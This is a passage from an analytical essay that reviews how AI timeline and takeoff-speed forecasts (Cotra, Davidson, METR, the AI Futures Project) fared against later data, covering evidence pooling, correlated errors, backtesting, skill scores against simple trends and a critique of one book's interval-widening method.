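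A range for a growth rate still assumes that a growth rate is the right way to describe progress. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a prepublication reviewer of Davidson's report thought a new "chain of thought" trick might bring a sudden advance, and argued that measures of algorithmic efficiency like Hernandez and Brown's couldn't capture this. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, were roughly that kind of change, though smaller than the reviewer thought possible.

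### More than one study

Cotra knew of more evidence on algorithms than she used. Besides the halving times of 16 months for ImageNet and 6 months for translation, she had a second-hand range of 13 to 36 months from an older study. A passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints also mentions commercial software for mixed integer programming, a type of optimisation problem. On fixed hardware, the software's solving time halved every 13 months between 1996 and 2017.

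If we take the middle of the older study's range and give all four figures equal weight, their geometric mean is about 13 months. Over five years, that produces a 26-fold gain, 1.0 OOM below the usual estimate, while Cotra's forecast was 1.6 to 2.0 OOMs below it. Equal weights are arbitrary, and the translation figure compares only two systems. Still, this change would have removed much of the error using evidence available in 2020.

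Comparing tasks can also reveal a pattern that an average would hide. Davidson's reviewer cited a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol, in which error fell with compute to the power of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for Transformers. The Transformer's advantage would grow by a further factor of about 150 between a run of 10²⁴ FLOP and one of 10³⁶. Gundlach and colleagues later measured the same kind of effect. The reviewer concluded that Davidson's model could be badly underestimating algorithmic progress.

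Averaging is also the wrong way to combine evidence that sets only a minimum. Davidson used several lines of evidence to estimate the effective FLOP gap, and the reviewer objected that some of them were only lower bounds. If one comparison shows that the gap is at least 2 orders of magnitude and another shows that it is at least 5, then the gap is at least 5, even though the average of the two figures is 3.5.

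Current models use more sources, but often for the parameters that are easier to estimate. For example, the AI Futures Project has three methods for estimating when coding will be automated but very little data on research taste.

### Errors that move together

When a modeller draws each input independently, high draws for some inputs tend to offset low draws for others. Suppose spending, chip prices and algorithms each have a standard error of 0.5 OOMs. If the errors are independent, the standard error of effective compute is 0.5 × √3, or 0.87 OOMs. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, it rises to 1.2 OOMs, and with perfect correlation it reaches 1.5.

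Cotra overestimated the cost of the largest training run by 0.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated algorithmic progress by at least 1.6. There is a good argument that errors in these two forecasts should be positively correlated, since an investment boom pays for both bigger training runs and more research. Her errors fit that pattern only if we measure spending by a laboratory's whole research budget instead of the cost of the final run.

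It seems better to model what causes the correlation between Cotra's three inputs than to guess its size. A sensible value would have been hard to choose in 2020, and one episode doesn't make it much easier now. Davidson's model already has research spending drive algorithmic progress.

METR's model draws most of its parameters independently, while the AI Futures Project links the parameter for how quickly AI gets better at coding to the one for how quickly its research taste improves. In 17% of the AI Futures Project's simulations, better taste alone would make each doubling of research speed take less than 0.7 times as long as the last. That share rises to 35% among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. Some of the difference would remain without the link, because some parameters affect progress both before and after a superhuman coder arrives. Daniel Kokotajlo isn't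 sure that an early arrival makes a fast takeoff more likely. He suspects that a late arrival could lead to an extremely fast takeoff, because developers would have accumulated so much computing power by then.

A related reform, varying several parameters at once in sensitivity tests, is easier to defend. Davidson changed one parameter at a time and left the others at their default values. The reviewer warned that this can mislead, because a parameter may matter much more when another is high, and asked for tests that average over the other parameters and examine them in pairs. In John Crox's re-run of the model, for example, faster growth saved more time with the original training requirement than with the lower one. METR's sensitivity analysis now averages over the other parameters, though it doesn't examine pairs.

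### Holding back the later years

Forecasters can also fit a forecasting method to data up to some year and score it on later years. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, did this for six methods and 38 language models. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. To predict each group after the first, they fitted each method to all the earlier groups.

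Two of the six methods predicted benchmark scores directly, one from training compute and the other from release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, then converted it into a score. That measure was either an Elo rating, based on which of two answers people preferred, or PC-1, a single number that summarises results on many benchmarks. The table gives the typical error on the leading models, in percentage points.

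| Starting from | Directly to the score | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute overall, but the compute figures covered only pre-training and didn't account for better algorithms. Release date also reflects algorithmic progress and gains made after pre-training. The result is therefore evidence against forecasting from physical compute alone, which neither Cotra nor Davidson did.

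Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores on three tests of AI agents for January 2026. For two of the tests, they made one forecast for a simple setup and another for the best published setups. The outcomes below are the end-of-2025 scores from Epoch AI's analysis of the AI Digest survey.

| Test | Forecast, simple setup | Forecast, best setup | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
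| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 54% | 87% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.73 | – | 1.13 |

The software forecast was 6 points too high and the cybersecurity forecast 16 points too low, compared with a typical error of 9.5 points in the backtest. The RE-Bench forecast was far too low, though METR had put little effort into getting the best performance from the models it was based on. The method predicted expert-level performance on RE-Bench, a score of 1, in December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The outcome was near the early end of that interval.

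The backtest was only a rough guide to accuracy a year ahead because some of its test periods lasted just two months and nearly all of its data predated reasoning models. The paper noted both problems and said its forecasts might be too conservative.

Testing against held-back data might not have revealed Cotra's main mistake. The ImageNet trend was fairly steady from 2012 to 2019, so a model fitted to its early years would probably have predicted the later ones well. This kind of test can show that a trend is unstable, but not that the forecaster chose the wrong task.

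A reviewer suggested running Davidson's model from 2012 to see how well it predicted the following decade, although Davidson had probably chosen some parameters to fit those years. This would have tested the model's predictions of growth in compute and algorithms, but not the feedback loop, which had barely begun.

### Beating a simple trend

A forecast's low error means little if extending a straight trend line would have done as well. One way to compare the two is a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the trend line's error. A positive score means the forecast was more accurate than the trend line.

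In 2020, the obvious trend for algorithmic progress was that the compute needed to reach a given performance on ImageNet halved every 16 months. That trend was too slow by 1.3 orders of magnitude over five years. Cotra's adjustment to it made her forecast worse, with an error of 1.6 to 2.0 orders of magnitude, so her score is between −0.3 and −0.6.

Her score on physical compute depends on the trend we choose. It is about 0.95 against the trend OpenAI published in 2018. Against Epoch AI's 2022 trend for all models, it is about 0.5 if Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and negative if Grok 4 used 2.9 × 10²⁶. Anyone who picks the trend afterwards can make the forecast look good or bad, so forecasters need to name the trend when they publish.

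Some forecasters now publish simple extrapolations next to their models. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's model, with Kokotajlo's settings, put the full automation of coding around 2029. Replacing the model's accelerating time horizons with steady exponential growth gave 2034, or 2030 if horizons kept doubling every four months, as they had recently. The group also extrapolated AI revenue from $20 billion at 4.1-fold growth a year, which gives $100 trillion at the end of 2031. It is too early to score these dates, but people will later be able to use them to check whether the model's extra detail helped.

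### Stating in advance what would change a parameter

When Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, readers couldn't easily tell how much of the change came from evidence. If she had written in 2020 that she would adopt the next good estimate of progress on ImageNet without adjusting it, Erdil and Besiroglu's nine-month halving time would have replaced her own at the end of 2022, whatever people around her thought about timelines.

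Kokotajlo published a partial list of this kind with the AI Futures Project's model. He said he would forecast earlier dates if time horizons kept growing at their recent pace or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later dates if revenue only doubled. He also promised to re-estimate the model's parameters once he had a reliable trend for how much AI speeds up programmers. In 2026, the group added a method based on that speed-up.

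The list leaves out how far each result would move a parameter, so he still had a lot of freedom to decide that after seeing the data. He also expected little evidence about takeoff speed within a year and thought disputes over the model's structure mattered more. METR's assessment of Anthropic came ten months later, and he hadn't said in advance how a result like that should change the takeoff parameters.

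### Validation methods from finance

In *The Validation Crisis* (2026), Kacper Saks combines several of these reforms into one proposal. Saks builds automated trading systems and self-published the book. He compares AI forecasters to a trader who tests 200 strategies on past prices and reports the best one. Even if none of the strategies works, the best of *N* will look good by luck, and this effect grows roughly as √(2 ln *N*). Saks argues that forecasters also choose among many possible models and don't account for that choice in their stated ranges.

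His remedy is to estimate how many alternatives a forecaster could have tried, widen the range to match, and then add an allowance for regulation that delays the use of AI. The result is 1.53 times as wide as Cotra's 2020 range and 2.02 times as wide as Davidson's range for the length of takeoff.

These factors are hard to defend. Saks assumes a past-performance score of 2.5 for every outside forecast he adjusts. He treats the span between Cotra's 10% and 80% dates as a 95% interval, although it contains only 70% of her probability. He does the same for Davidson with a span that contains only 55%. He also includes regulatory delays, which don't belong in forecasts of what developers could afford or what AI could do. Without those delays, the factors fall to 1.28 and 1.69.

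A bigger problem is that the adjustment moves Cotra's forecast later, which worsens her largest known error, since that error had already made the forecast too late. The adjustment leaves the early end of her range at 2031 and moves the late end from 2100 to 2119. After the allowance for regulation, the median moves from 2052 to 2075. The diagnosis behind the adjustment doesn't fit her case well either, because her estimate of algorithmic progress suffered from too little searching.

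Before doing the calculation, Saks registered a prediction that the adjustment for alternatives would widen Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast, which put human-level AI around 2027, by a factor of at least 2.3. The actual factor was 1.285. He reports the failure prominently and attributes it to his own overconfidence, but says "the framework worked". By that standard, no value of the factor could have counted against the framework. A proper test would check whether the widened ranges contain later outcomes about as often as they should, and he hasn't done that.

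Saks's template for registering a forecast is more useful than the widening factor. Forecasters who use it record their method, the alternatives they tried, and a date and rule for judging the result, all in a form that nobody can edit unnoticed. Cotra's draft would have been easier to judge if a fixed copy had been kept. Following the template takes some effort, though, and Saks admits that his own predictions lack dates for checking them.

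### The case against large revisions

For most purposes, the five years of data count as one episode rather than five independent tests, because the same boom in language models affected spending, hiring and algorithms throughout the period.

Suppose a cautious forecaster started with a halving time of 18 months and a range of 8 months to 3.5 years. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues found a halving time of 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3. Weighting the two estimates by their precision gives about 10 months, or 2.3-fold progress a year. If doubts about the study's method double its uncertainty, the result is about 13 months, or 1.9-fold. Both rates are much faster than Cotra's 1.2- to 1.4-fold, so the case for raising her figure is strong. But it doesn't follow that the forecaster should raise it to threefold, let alone sixfold.

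Errors in the inputs also say little about feedback, since the same progress is compatible with very different returns to research.

The AI Futures Project's revised forecast shows how much a model's structure can matter. Its December 2025 model predicted a superhuman coder three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, and the group says that better modelling changed its views more than new data did. About two years of a five-year delay came from giving early automation a smaller effect. Updated parameters, slower growth in compute and staff, and the need for experiments each added about a year. Part of the old model's estimate of early automation came from a software bug. Checking Cotra's inputs against the record would not have revealed any of this.

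Raising every growth rate after one underestimate can easily overshoot, as Cotra's 2022 correction to FLOP per dollar did. Based on what is publicly known, training compute in 2026 has so far also been closer to her original forecast of a slowdown than to an extension of the fivefold trend.

Growth could slow further. In METR's model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then annual growth falls from twofold in 2030 to 1.25-fold by 2058. Four years of 2.6-fold growth would multiply compute by 46, compared with 625 for fivefold growth. If new algorithms look so efficient partly because training runs are larger, measured algorithmic progress would slow too. Kokotajlo gives another reason for caution about the fast gains since 2024. Companies were expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, and they can't keep that up once it takes most of their training compute.

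### Which changes survive

The small sample strengthens the case for ranges. Forecasters with little data should be less certain, and a range doesn't require them to decide whether recent growth will continue. The ranges need to cover the present rate of algorithmic progress, any cap on it and the future growth of compute, for which current models still tend to use single values. The ranges should also allow for mistakes in the model itself. Eli Lifland did this by hand in December 2025, when he moved his median for the full automation of coding from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors and shortages of data.

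The record also justifies using several tasks and methods, because doing so would have improved the 2020 forecast with evidence that Cotra already had. It supports naming a simple trend for comparison and stating beforehand what would change a parameter, since both take little effort and make each new year of data more informative. Holding back later years of data to test a forecasting method is worthwhile for spending, chip prices and benchmark scores, as long as nobody mistakes a good result over a few months for accuracy over a decade.

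The record doesn't support any particular value for the correlations between inputs, but a modeller can run the simulation with and without them and publish both results. Modellers should test Saks's widening factors against real outcomes before using them.

The record justifies a substantial increase in the central estimate for the rate of algorithmic progress. It doesn't justify a similar increase in Cotra's growth rate for spending, which was nearly right until 2025, or in the strength of the feedback from AI research. The ranges for feedback should stay wide until researchers have measured how much AI speeds up research at several levels of AI ability, preferably at a company whose supply of chips isn't growing fourfold a year.
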